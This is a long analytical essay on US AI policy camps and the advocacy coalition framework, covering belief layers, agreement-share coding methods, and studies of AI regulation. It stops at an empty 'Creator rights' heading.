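# Can opposed AI policy camps sustain agreement beyond shared opposition to capture?

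## The four camps, regulatory capture and the advocacy coalition framework

Arguments over AI policy in the United States are mostly about who may build and release powerful AI systems, on what terms, and whether the federal government or the states set those terms. Four camps take part in most of these arguments. The AI safety camp wants government to guard against disasters that advanced systems could cause. The open-source camp wants anyone to be free to obtain and alter AI models. Accelerationists want the technology to advance as fast as it can, with few rules. The creator-rights camp represents the writers, musicians, actors and artists whose work companies have used to train their models.

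The four camps quarrel constantly, yet each says it opposes regulatory capture, and camps that normally fight each other have sometimes opposed the same bill. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why some political alliances last for decades and others break up within a year, mostly in disputes over water, energy and pollution. One of their main tools is the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), a theory of policymaking.

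### Capture, preemption and open weights

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it exists to restrain, or to serve some of those firms against their rivals. In American aviation, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board and its short-lived predecessor decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. In those forty years they admitted no new major airline. Carriers that flew only inside California or Texas, beyond the board's reach, charged far less. This did not require bribery. The board's officials dealt every day with the existing airlines, but not with the people who would have flown on new ones.

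Preemption occurs when a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The 1978 act, for example, barred states from regulating airline prices and routes so that no state could rebuild the controls Congress had just removed. Federal law can also set a minimum and let the states go further, as it does with wages. The effect of preemption on an industry therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI to replace conflicting state rules. Someone could object that this standard is too weak or, as a separate matter, that the states should decide.

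A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. These are called open-weight models. People often call them "open source" too, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code and a detailed account of the training data.

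### Who the camps are

The AI safety camp believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and wants government to require tests and disclosure from the companies closest to building it. Some members want a halt. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the camp to the Extropians, a mid-1990s internet mailing list of technological optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued there for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The online community LessWrong grew out of his later writing. Much of the camp's money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and especially from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016.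 Justen works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, which the guide discloses. Since 2023 the camp has also included prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its members disagree about Anthropic, a leading AI developer whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Some see it as a hypocrite racing towards the danger it warns of, while others see it as a cautious company that might set a standard for the rest.

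The open-source camp grew out of the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s on the principle that people should be able to read, change and share the programs they run. Applied to AI, this means a right to publish weights without a government licence, and no liability for what others later do with them. The camp includes Hugging Face, the site where developers post and download models, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It also included EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that began training open language models in 2020. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, later became one of the most vocal advocates of stopping the race to superhuman AI, so one person can belong to both this camp and the safety camp over a career. The open-source camp overlaps more with the accelerationists. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy writer critical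 of the accelerationists, counted among them Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights.

Accelerationists want little regulation and prefer a single light national rule to fifty state ones. Their name comes from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which began on Twitter in late 2022 as a half-serious philosophy about civilisation's duty to capture more energy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it a more practical form. According to Justen, accelerationists worry that governments will use AI rules to control people, that established companies will use talk of safety to shut out start-ups, and that delay will lead to deaths that better technology could have prevented. Fewer people have used the e/acc label since its peak in 2024, but technology investors around President Trump took up the outlook, among them David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto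 czar. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that build on open models, so it often argues the open-source case as well.

The creator-rights camp wants AI companies to ask permission before training on people's work, to pay for it, and to disclose what they used. Actors and musicians also want control over digital copies of their faces and voices. The camp grew out of copyright bodies and unions much older than AI. The Authors Guild, which dates from 1912, sued OpenAI in 2023, the year Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike and won contract limits on AI. Justen gives this camp no separate place on the map and puts copyright complaints under a left-leaning group that is hostile to AI products in general. That label fits some illustrators better than it fits record companies and publishers, which joined the cause for commercial reasons. Membership overlaps with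 the safety camp. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, has argued that AI companies should pay the people whose work trains their models, and he signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Other analyses divide the field into two camps. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, a study co-written with Maya M. Müller-Perron that applies the ACF to the Biden years, has one coalition favouring minimal regulation and one favouring stricter controls. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, distinguished optimists from sceptics about regulation. Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which is firmly sceptical of regulation. Mehlman and Perault's best example is a warning about capture from two organisations that had rarely agreed about technology. Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary inquiry that large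 AI companies must not become a government-protected cartel. The Open Markets Institute, an antitrust group, told the same inquiry that incumbents might use their economic weight to influence regulators. The inquiry's report cited the two side by side.

Mehlman and Perault thought this made the firm and the institute allies of a new kind, but added that nobody could yet know whether such alliances would last. A two-way split can't settle that, because it shows which side people took but not why. Sorting people into four camps by outlook is a better starting point, though still a rough one. The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) provides terms for describing their reasons.

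### Subsystems and layers of belief

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began the ACF in the 1980s. Weible and Nohrstedt recount in *The advocacy coalition framework* that they were dissatisfied with models that divided policymaking into tidy stages and treated participants as rational calculators. They wanted to explain long conflicts over both goals and technical facts. Researchers first applied the theory to American energy and environmental policy, and later to many other subjects, including taxation, drugs, education and domestic violence. This account relies mainly on Sabatier and Weible's 2007 chapter in *Theories of the Policy Process*.

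The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, meaning the people and institutions that regularly try to shape policy on one subject in one territory. California water policy is the standard example. Modern policy is so complicated that anyone who hopes to influence it has to specialise, and the specialists on a subject end up dealing with one another year after year. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and judges. Sabatier and Weible advise identifying a subsystem's boundaries by the institutions that make people interact. Car pollution counts as a separate subsystem from air pollution in general because it has its own title in the Clean Air Act, agency offices and lobbyists.

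By that test, AI policy has unclear boundaries. The creator-rights camp comes from copyright, an old subsystem with its own courts, lawyers and federal office, while the people who worry about extinction had no existing subsystem.

Within a subsystem, people hold beliefs in three layers. Suppose a state government proposes a dam above a small town. Deep core beliefs are general convictions that apply to all subjects, such as whether people should master nature or live within its limits, how much to trust government, and how to weigh liberty against equality. Most of these form in childhood and hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply to one whole subject, here how the state manages its rivers. They include whether the main problem is drought or the loss of living rivers, whether the farmers downstream count for more than the families in the valley, and whether engineers or local voters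 should decide. Secondary beliefs concern the particular dam, such as its height, the fish ladder, and the price per acre for flooded land. People revise secondary beliefs most easily, because doing so takes less evidence and unsettles less of what they think.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith listed eleven components of the policy core. Two or three are usually enough to tell the main coalitions apart, but the others can matter, as Weible and Sabatier found in a dispute over marine reserves off California. Commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the reserves, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem, and each group worked mostly with its own members.

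### What holds a coalition together

In the ACF, an advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations that share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Coordination can be strong, as when groups draw up and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when each group watches its allies and adjusts its own campaign to fit. Weak coordination takes little effort, which helps explain why coalitions survive even though each member is tempted to let the others do the work.

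A coalition is defined by its shared policy core beliefs, which Sabatier treated as its "basic glue", a phrase that Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes from his 1998 work. In 2007 he and Weible narrowed the claim a little, suggesting that the strongest glue might be people's preferences on the big question that has divided the subsystem for years, such as whether to develop land or preserve it. Deep core beliefs influence policy core beliefs but do not determine them. Sabatier and Weible give the example of conservatives who favour markets almost everywhere but accept a good deal of government intervention against water pollution because they think markets fail there.

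So two groups can form a lasting coalition without sharing a philosophy. In the dam dispute, a libertarian rancher and a socialist ecologist would vote differently on nearly everything, but if both think that rivers are the state's main concern, that valley families come before distant farmers and that local people should decide, they can work together on one river dispute after another. Conversely, two lifelong environmentalists may agree about humanity's place in nature but take opposite sides on the dam, because one puts the climate first and wants hydropower while the other puts the river first.

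Something like the second case has happened in AI. According to Justen, the typical AI safety advocate generally favours technology, and the movement started among people who wanted the same future that accelerationists want now. That shared optimism has not united the two camps in one coalition. They disagree about what the main danger is, which is a policy core question.

The political scientist Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that shared beliefs don't by themselves explain why people coordinate. When Weible later asked participants in the marine reserves dispute whom they sought to coordinate with, their answers did cluster by policy core beliefs. Some studies have also found that self-interest weighs more with groups that exist to make money than with groups that exist for a cause, so a chipmaker and an e/acc blogger may support the same bill for different reasons. *Coalitions, coordination,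 and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 works on the ACF, concludes that shared beliefs remain essential but that resources and trust also shape who works with whom.

A more serious doubt concerns young subsystems. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations in three new Swiss disputes, over fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance. They grouped the organisations by belief and asked each one which others it strongly coordinated with. Organisations that agreed on the policy core often disagreed on secondary beliefs, and beliefs predicted coordination poorly. On food waste, members of the smaller policy core group reported 17 per cent of the possible ties among themselves and 25 per cent of those to the larger group. In settings like these, people may work together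 because they have the same opponent or need each other's resources, forming what earlier researchers called coalitions of convenience.

Some of the weakness may come from the measurement. The survey asked organisations to rate values such as public health and economic efficiency as high, medium or low priorities. Few will call public health a low priority, and the groups looked much alike on two of the three issues. Even so, members of five of the six policy core groups coordinated more with one another than with the other group. The policy core seems to have some influence in a young subsystem, though less than in an established one.

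*How new issues become polarized*, a study of how legislators first approached AI policy, describes an issue with no existing subsystem, settled coalitions or obvious institutional home. AI policy has matured since, with state laws on the books and lobbyists who work on little else. But Ingold and colleagues count uncertainty over which level of government is responsible as a sign of a nascent subsystem, and the preemption fight shows that AI policy still has that uncertainty. An alliance between AI camps could therefore easily be one of convenience.

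### The devil shift

People in a long political fight tend to see their opponents as less trustworthy, more malicious and more powerful than they really are. Sabatier and his colleagues named this the devil shift. It comes from two ordinary habits of mind. People filter new information through what they already believe, so when opponents read the same study and draw the opposite conclusion, they look dishonest. People also feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember defeats better than victories, which makes the other side seem more powerful than it is.

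The result reinforces itself. People who think their opponents are wicked and strong avoid them and spend more time with allies, so they encounter little that might correct their view. Offers of compromise look like tricks to them. Allies also overestimate what they would lose by drifting apart, so they hold together more tightly. Conflict can therefore last a long time, even where the two sides could have agreed on half the details.

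*Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) examined nine Swiss policy processes and found more support for the claim that people exaggerate their opponents' malice than for the claim that they exaggerate their opponents' power. Interest groups, parties and powerful players showed the devil shift more than state officials did, which is a point in favour of having officials mediate.

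Accusations of capture are prone to the devil shift. People can check whether a rule would favour big companies, but evidence about the rule does little to settle whether its supporters want it for that reason, as accelerationists often say of the safety camp and of Anthropic. Suspicion is not always wrong, though. Hausenloy puts the technology giants' reported federal lobbying in 2024 at a record $61.5 million, and an opponent with that much to spend is powerful. The devil shift is the part of the fear that goes beyond the facts, and it is hard for people involved in a dispute to judge how large that part is.

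Two camps that sign the same letter against the same bill may share only a target. Each then opposes the bill for its own reasons, and little keeps them together once it is defeated. If they share a policy core, meaning they agree on what the problem with AI is, whose welfare counts and who should decide, the ACF gives reason to expect them to be working together a decade later. They may also share a deeper view of government or human nature that would put them on the same side in arguments unrelated to AI, but whether that leads them to cooperate on AI still depends on the policy core. The signatures look the same in every case, so judging how long the agreement will last requires finding out what the camps share.

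## How to sort a camp's beliefs into layers

Beliefs can't be observed directly, so researchers who use the ACF infer them from what groups publish, what their witnesses tell legislators and how they answer questionnaires. They usually decide what the subsystem covers, choose documents, list claims for each layer, record which side each group takes on each claim, count the matches, and then compare the result with who actually works together. The choices they make at each step can change the answer.

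### Boundaries and documents

The boundary of the study has to be set first because it determines which layer a belief belongs to. According to Sabatier and Weible, people around Lake Tahoe disagree over whether to develop land or preserve it, but might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. The slope rule is a secondary matter in a study of the whole basin, but it is the main question in a study of only the steep slopes, and there people who oppose each other everywhere else in the basin would look like natural allies.

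Whether developers need permission to train a model on a novel is the central question in a study of training data, but only one of dozens in a study of AI policy as a whole. A narrow study covers participants who all know one another. A wider one also includes groups that meet only occasionally, which matters here because alliances between camps usually involve such groups. For the four camps, the boundary is better drawn around American AI policy, both state and federal, because the preemption fight is about which level should decide.

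The researcher then needs a list of organisations. Ingold and colleagues listed those with formal authority over the issue, added those that took part while officials were making decisions, and asked a few experts who was missing. They recommend relying most on the experts when an issue is new, because few organisations have a formal role yet.

Different documents reveal different layers. A founding statement is the best place to look for deep core beliefs because it usually explains why a group wants what it wants, but the group wrote it for supporters and it may be years out of date. Consultation replies are easier to compare, since every group writes to the same officials about the same proposal at about the same time. But groups mostly answer what the officials asked, in terms they think the officials will like. American regulators also invite public comments, and *Honest Brokers in AI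 Regulation* (2026) examines how those comments introduce evidence to them. At a hearing, legislators can press a witness to say which of two good things matters more, though committees choose whom to invite.

Joint letters are a poor source for a camp's beliefs because the drafters cut whatever any signatory objected to. A researcher who codes beliefs from the letters will find only agreement. They are better saved for the later question of who works with whom.

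Asking every group about every claim in a questionnaire leaves fewer blanks, but many organisations don't reply. In the three Swiss disputes that Ingold and colleagues studied, between 54 and 71 per cent replied. For *How new issues become polarized*, researchers emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI and got answers from 129 offices.

### Writing and coding the items

A useful belief item is a claim that some participants would reject, such as "The main danger from AI is that a few companies will control it." "Public safety matters" is useless because nobody will oppose it. Policy core items should cover at least what the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare comes first and who should decide. A longer list is more likely to reveal a split like the one between California's commercial and recreational fishers.

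When an issue is new, people may not have worked out their positions yet, and the researcher may not know what to ask. In their study of fracking, Ingold and colleagues took their policy core items from studies of Swiss energy policy and of fracking disputes elsewhere, and their secondary items from existing environmental rules. A researcher on AI could borrow items from copyright and product safety in the same way.

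The alternative is to choose the items on which participants disagree most. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 551 organisations involved in climate policy in nine countries rated statements on a five-point scale. For each country, they kept the ten statements that divided opinion most. Earlier work on the same survey had found that agreement on those statements was more likely to go with cooperation than agreement on policy core beliefs that researchers had defined beforehand. The method can also handle beliefs that move between layers. Nuclear power is in theory a secondary matter, because it is one instrument for cutting emissions, but in many countries people fight over it as a question of values.

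A list of items chosen because they divide people will understate how much people agree. This matters little for predicting who cooperates, but a great deal for measuring how far two camps agree. For that purpose, the researcher should write the list in advance and mark the divisive items afterwards.

Coding means reading the documents and marking each group as for, against or silent on each item, along with the sentence that justifies the mark and the date of that sentence. Ingold and colleagues used four grades for policy instruments, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, which captures how much a group cares. That works in a questionnaire, where the organisation grades itself, but three marks are safer for documents because two readers will often disagree about whether a press release expresses partial or strong support. At least two people should code the same sample separately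 and compare their results. If a group contradicts itself, its position on a named bill should count for more than a general statement, because taking a position on a bill makes enemies.

### The agreement share

The agreement share measures how often two groups take the same side. A researcher computes it separately for each layer:

agreement share = items on which both groups take the same side ÷ items on which both groups take a side

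The calculation excludes items on which either group is silent. In an invented example, a state is debating AI in its hospitals, and a researcher has coded a nurses' union and a trade association of medical software companies on fifteen items.

| Layer | Item | Nurses' union | Software association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Government should step in where markets leave people unprotected | for | silent |
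| Deep core | New technology generally improves people's lives | silent | for |
| Deep core | People who do a job should have a share in running it | for | silent |
| Deep core | Competition serves the public better than planning | against | for |
| Deep core | Everyone deserves medical care, whatever they can pay | for | for |
| Policy core | The main danger is that staff lose the power to overrule software | for | against |
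| Policy core | Most errors come from bad software, not badly trained staff | for | against |
| Policy core | Patients' safety comes before hospitals' budgets | for | for |
| Policy core | The state, not each hospital, should decide which tools are safe | for | against |
| Policy core | Nurses should vote on whether their hospital adopts a tool | for | against |
| Secondary | Hospitals must tell patients when software helped with a diagnosis | for | for |
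| Secondary | Companies must report serious errors within 30 days | for | for |
| Secondary | Hospitals must keep records of the software's advice for five years | for | for |
| Secondary | The state should pay for staff training | for | for |
| Secondary | Small clinics are exempt for two years | against | for |

The agreement share is 80 per cent on secondary beliefs (four of five) and 20 per cent on the policy core (one of five). The one policy core belief they share is patients' safety, which neither group could publicly reject. Together they could get a bill on error reports through the legislature this year. The nurses would support it because the reports might help make the case for giving staff a veto, and the companies would support it because a modest reporting law might make licensing look unnecessary. They would be on opposite sides when somebody proposed licensing next year,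 and each might accuse the other of bad faith.

By contrast, if two nurses' unions agreed on all five policy core items but disagreed over whether companies should have 30 or 90 days to report an error, under the ACF we would expect them to settle the disagreement and still be working together years later.

The agreement share for deep core beliefs is 50 per cent, but it is based on only two of the five items, because one group or the other was silent on three. Counting each silence as agreement would raise the share to 80 per cent, and counting it as disagreement would lower it to 20. Anyone who reports an agreement share should therefore also report the number of items used to calculate it.

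Five items per layer are enough for an illustration but too few for a real study. If both groups answered every item by tossing a coin, they would match on at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time. With fifteen items, the chance of matching on at least twelve is under 2 per cent.

Something like the hospital bargain happened in Idaho in 2019. *How new issues become polarized* describes a legislative hearing there on a bill about software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill said the software could introduce racial bias. One legislator denied that there was such bias, and a defence lawyer called the problem theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor then dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias but kept the requirement that they be open to public inspection, and the legislature passed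 the bill unanimously. Legislators agreed on the inspection rule without agreeing on whether there was a bias problem.

### Checking who works together, and when

An agreement share doesn't show whether two groups coordinate, so the next step is to find out which ones do. The researcher can ask organisations to name their partners, as Ingold and colleagues did, or look for joint filings, shared lobbyists and common funders. Asking can uncover private contact if people are willing to admit to it. Public records are easier to verify, but a single joint letter is weak evidence of coordination because signing one takes little effort.

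Satoh and colleagues measured how far each organisation's beliefs lay from those of its long-term partners. Suppose an organisation gives a statement 5 out of 5 and its three partners give it 5, 4 and 2. The differences are 0, 1 and 3, and the square root of their average square is about 1.8. An organisation that fully agrees with all its partners scores zero. Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila (2023), in *The Advocacy Coalition Index*, went further and combined belief similarity and coordination in one index, which they tried out on climate policy in Finland and Sweden. The combined index helps in comparing countries. For judging a particular alliance, it is safer to keep the two measurements separate, because an alliance with close coordination and little agreement on the policy core could get a score in the middle of the combined scale.

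Groups that share policy core beliefs and coordinate are an advocacy coalition in the ACF's sense. Groups that share the beliefs but don't coordinate might become one if someone introduced them. Groups that coordinate heavily but share few policy core beliefs are probably in an alliance of convenience, like the nurses and the software companies.

Beliefs and partners both change, so the researcher has to repeat the exercise with the same items, ideally after every major bill. Discourse network analysis suits this. Researchers record each public statement with its speaker, its date and the idea it supports or opposes, then link speakers who take the same side. *Public contestation over agricultural pollution* uses this method to follow how coalitions in a farming dispute formed over time. The method depends on who gets into the public debate, so an organisation that lobbies quietly may hardly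 appear.

### Two studies of AI policy

Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the ACF's layers to the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission consulted the public on a white paper about AI in 2020, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Lake started with 440 position papers from the consultation and kept 326, discarding those that were too short or not in English. He then wrote rules that searched each sentence for words that indicated particular beliefs. "Dignity" marked a deep core belief about fundamental rights, for instance, and "certification" marked a policy core belief about standards. The rules gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. He added up the weights by theme to profile what each paper emphasised, then used an algorithm to group papers with similar profiles.

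Lake settled on six clusters. The largest focused mainly on technical governance (standards, certification and risk assessment) and included companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. In a rights cluster, NGOs supplied about 43.5 per cent of the papers, and universities and businesses about 14.5 per cent each. Companies and business associations made up about 70 per cent of an industry cluster, whose papers focused on legal certainty and the cost of compliance. The other three were an innovation cluster of start-ups and their networks, a small medical cluster, and a mixed group with no dominant theme. Six was a compromise, as five clusters gave almost the same picture and Lake's diagnostics showed no single natural number.

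Lake then compared each cluster's profile with the white paper and with the final Act, measuring how similar their mixes of themes were. All six clusters were less similar to the Act than to the white paper. The drop was smallest for the technical governance cluster, followed closely by the mixed group, and largest for the innovation and industry clusters, with the rights cluster in between. Claims framed as workable duties, such as human oversight or a ban on a particular practice, carried over into law more visibly than broad appeals to ethics or growth. Lake attributes this to the fact that a law has to specify who must do what and who checks.

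The ranking is plausible, but the coding makes it hard to know how much weight to give it. The rules recorded a paper's topics, not its positions. They put a sentence in which the biometrics company IDEMIA wanted citizens to hear about the benefits of facial recognition under biometrics and surveillance, where a complaint about the technology could also go. They counted another sentence as a deep core belief about markets because it contained the name of the Catalan Competition Authority. One of the words that marked the governance theme was "regulation", and the AI Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout, so part of that theme's growth may come from the wording of EU laws. The main text of the thesis also puts the share of sentences the rules caught at about 9 per cent, while an appendix implies it was nearly half in a typical paper.

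Lake's data cover one moment of consultation and one finished law, but not the bargaining in between, so he does not claim that any group caused any outcome. His clusters are sets of papers with similar emphases. He did not check whether their writers ever worked together, and he suggests adding joint signatures to find out. He is less convincing when he treats the industry cluster's loss as a sign that lobbying capture does not explain the Act, because capture usually happens in exemptions and thresholds, where a count of themes would miss it.

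The Maastricht study of the Biden years, which sorted American AI policy into two coalitions, focused more on power, covering each coalition's resources and strategies as well as its beliefs. It took some coding categories from the ACF and others from the texts. It called the coalition that wanted minimal rules "innovation regulationists" and the one that wanted stricter controls "ethical regulationists", and concluded that the first had steered policy towards limited regulation. That may be right, but Congress passes few laws on most subjects, so a coalition that wants little legislation will often look influential.

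### Where the count misleads

Some statements are strategic. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, supported the Idaho bill, and its director told legislators that transparency was the heart of it. The software he wanted to open up was part of a reform that threatened cash bail, which is how those companies make their money. A coder would mark the coalition as supporting transparency, and the belief may even be sincere. The coder can test this by looking for a case where the principle would work against the group's interests. Saying different things to members and officials, or changing principles when interests change, also suggests that a group's statements are strategic. Even sincere beliefs can give way. Sabatier and Weible cite a study by Daniel Nohrstedt, which found that political actors had traded some policy core beliefs for party unity and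 votes.

A group's silence on some items can make its agreement with others look broader than it is, even when the researcher leaves those items out of the calculation. A musicians' union that writes only about voice cloning may match every other group on the two items it mentions, and so appear to agree with them broadly. A sign of this problem is a specialist group that has high agreement shares with every other group, each based on very few items. Writing to the group to ask for its view on the missing items is an easy remedy that researchers working from documents could use more often.

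Umbrella bodies hide disagreements among their members. Satoh and colleagues point out that one national business association may speak for both heavy manufacturers and green technology firms, which can have very different views on climate policy. Vague language and silence on the most contested issue are clues to a split, and members' own replies often reveal it. The researcher should then code the members separately and treat the umbrella's statement like a joint letter. An organisation's official position can also hide disagreement among its staff. The nine-country climate survey had one person give each organisation's official position, so the answers don't show how many colleagues disagreed.

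An early count will also overstate agreement when an issue is too new for participants to have settled views. This was true of American state legislators' views on AI. *How new issues become polarized* reports that in late 2021 and early 2022, 65 per cent of those who answered thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Its social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. The parties differed more on the role of government, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans choosing formal regulation. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only 129 replies, but the pattern fits what the legislators did.

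In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, a small block of Republicans voted against a bill requiring firms that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though it had no enforcement provisions. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a straight party-line vote, although a facial recognition bill won Republican votes the following year. Researchers warn that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus" that would not survive more detailed rules. By the time of President Trump's AI Action Plan in July 2025, Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* was describing AI policy as "an ideologically polarized battleground".

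A researcher can use a survey to check, before any votes, whether two groups agree on more than a phrase. If both groups agree that AI needs careful management, the researcher should next ask who would manage it and what the managers could forbid. If the share who agree falls with each more specific question, the groups were mostly agreeing on the phrase.

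## What the four camps believe, layer by layer

Each camp set out its beliefs in one or two founding texts. Most of these texts date from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Members' writing from 2025 and 2026 shows how much of those beliefs they still hold. Three of the four camps relied mainly on joint statements, so the signatories matter as much as the text.

### Accelerationists

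Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, made a moral case for speed. He argued that economies can grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concluded that only technology can sustain growth forever, and he called advancing it one of the most virtuous things a person can do. AI could find cures and prevent car crashes, so he wrote that any slowdown "will cost lives", and he called these preventable deaths a form of murder. He wanted to abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold a technology back until they know it is safe, and blamed it for stopping nuclear power. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names used by the campaign against technology.

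He had a similar faith in markets. He argued that buyers and sellers know things no planner can, and that a company that fails its customers must change or close. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, which he took to mean that innovation is philanthropy at a ratio of 50 to one. But that estimate describes how the gains are shared and leaves out the losses of people outside the bargain, such as a novelist whose books trained a model that now writes novels.

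Andreessen's firm has not backed away from any of this. In January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 discussion of the essay, under the heading "Perennial". Other accelerationists have changed their positions. In *Failing the Future*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht described in spring 2026 how the camp's main request had changed from a ban on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, to a "national framework". By then OpenAI had published an Industrial Policy Blueprint that asked for minimal guardrails and for a society able to withstand rapid change, with ideas such as transfer payments and shorter working weeks. Andreessen had written in 2023 that a universal basic income "would turn people into zoo animals". Disagreement about such payments is a deep core matter because it concerns what a government owes its citizens.

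Leicht was not sure the change was real. The camp's political operatives were still fighting mildly safety-minded state bills, and he thought the blueprint might be meant only to placate employees and politicians who wanted a kinder message.

### AI safety

The Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories Justen lists include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of the companies building the technology could sign because the sentence commits nobody to any particular action. More specific demands that year divided people at once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a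 six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Time* that a pause was not enough and developers should shut everything down.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want nobody to develop superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is about who should decide, since the public could still refuse even if every expert were satisfied.

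The institute's list of harms starts with economic displacement and disempowerment and ends with extinction. Justen sees the same broadening across the whole camp, which now also worries about lost jobs and concentrated power. He says its common thread is anger at companies that gain enormous power without taking responsibility for the damage they do to others. This broadening has helped the camp find new allies. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, as supporters of the same call, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among more than 50,000 signatories. Their shared support doesn't show that Bannon and Hinton agree about what AI is likely to do.

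The camp's old quarrel over Anthropic has sharpened as the camp's demands have hardened. Someone who trusts Anthropic to set a good example could easily sign the 2023 sentence, but the 2025 text asks for a ban on the kind of system the leading companies are trying to build. Personal ties make the quarrel worse. Justen reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the camp's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of that funder's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and in early 2025 he reportedly moved a stake now worth over $500 million into a separate non-profit.

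### Open source

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, signed by more than 1,800 people in 2023, conceded that people can abuse open models, but held that the same is true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Most of this is a factual claim based on experience with software, where more readers find more bugs. It applies only partly to model weights. Outsiders can find a model's faults more easily if they have the weights, but the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

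The signatories admitted to different views on how developers should release open models, which reflects how varied the group was. It included Yann LeCun of Meta, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the AI industry's sharper critics, and Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial bias in facial recognition. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would presumably have agreed. A later petition, the Mozilla Foundation's *Support Mozilla's Call for Trustworthy AI*, calls for openness with safeguards against misuse, policies to prevent monopolies, and enforceable regulation in place of self-regulation. Those demands would have been harder for the two companies to accept, since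 Marc Andreessen had written that markets prevent monopolies without help.

So the camp has a commercial wing, which mostly wants government to leave open models alone, and a civic wing, which also wants government to restrain the large companies. Some of the civic wing is close to the creator-rights camp. Catherine Stihler of Creative Commons, the non-profit whose licences let people share their work freely, signed the joint statement. The principles in Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023) mention rights holders' calls for credit, consent and compensation as background, without endorsing them. The Mozilla Foundation's *8 Rules for AI from Creative Communities* go a little further and would have AI trace and credit its sources, which is much less of a burden on developers than getting permission.

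### Creator rights

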